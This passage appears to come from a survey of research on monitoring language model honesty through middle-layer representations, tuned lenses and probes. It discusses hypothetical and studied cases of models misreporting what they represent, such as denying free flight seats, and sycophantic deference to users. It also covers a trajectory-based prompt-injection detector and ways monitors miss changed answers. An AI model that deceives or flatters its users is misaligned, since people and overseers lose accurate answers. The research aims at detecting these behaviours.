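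A middle-layer answer is better evidence of what the model believes if the monitor reads it at a layer fixed in advance, with a lens or probe that also works on questions where the model has no reason to mislead. The evidence is also better if the answer affects other things the model does. Suppose a model tells a customer that a flight is full, but a middle layer indicates that seats are free. If the model also reserves one of those seats for someone else, and changing the middle-layer state stops the reservation, the model was relying on the information it denied. The evidence would be stronger still if the model gave the true answer to a colleague and the false one only to the customer. None of the studies above includes a test of this kind.

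Even strong evidence that a middle layer represents the right answer doesn't show that the model is dishonest if the text calls for a false statement. A model that continues the pattern in 40 mislabelled examples, writes dialogue for a liar or argues an assigned side in a debate may represent the truth and write something else without misreporting anything.

Sycophancy is closer to dishonesty, but a model that agrees with its user may be treating the user's opinion as evidence, in which case an expert's opinion should count for more than a beginner's. In experiments by Wang, Li and colleagues, claimed expertise changed the rate of agreement by at most 4.4 percentage points. The models also agreed more often with "I believe" than with "They believe", by 13.6% on average, even when the prompts described equally expert people. These results look more like deference to whoever is speaking than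 like weighing evidence. But the seven models included plain text predictors such as Pythia and OPT, which may have repeated an option just because the prompt made it prominent.

*LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, a 2026 paper on a "shared sycophancy-lying circuit", states the stronger interpretation in its title. A shared circuit would be better evidence than an isolated middle-layer answer, because it would link agreement to a mechanism that also operates when the model lies. But such a finding might not hold for other models. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) compares agreement on facts with agreement on opinions, where there may be no truth to misreport. Gemma-3-12B-IT represents the two in a more unified way than Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct does.

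A monitor can use trajectories without interpreting them as beliefs. To detect *prompt injections*, which are hostile instructions hidden in a text, Belrose and colleagues recorded the tuned lens's trajectories for ordinary prompts to Pythia 12B, then flagged prompts whose trajectories were unusual by comparison. The detector was perfect or nearly so on five of nine tasks but much weaker on others, such as science questions. A simpler method, which measured how unusual the hidden state was at one middle layer, did about as well or better on most tasks. Even a successful detector would not show where to intervene. *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale* reports that the components where a behaviour is most visible need not be those where intervention works best.

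The absence of a right answer in the middle layers does not prove that the model is honest either. In the sycophancy study, a monitor that looked for an overridden answer would have detected nothing suspicious in Llama 3.1 8B, but asking the question again without the user's opinion was enough to show that the model's answer had changed.
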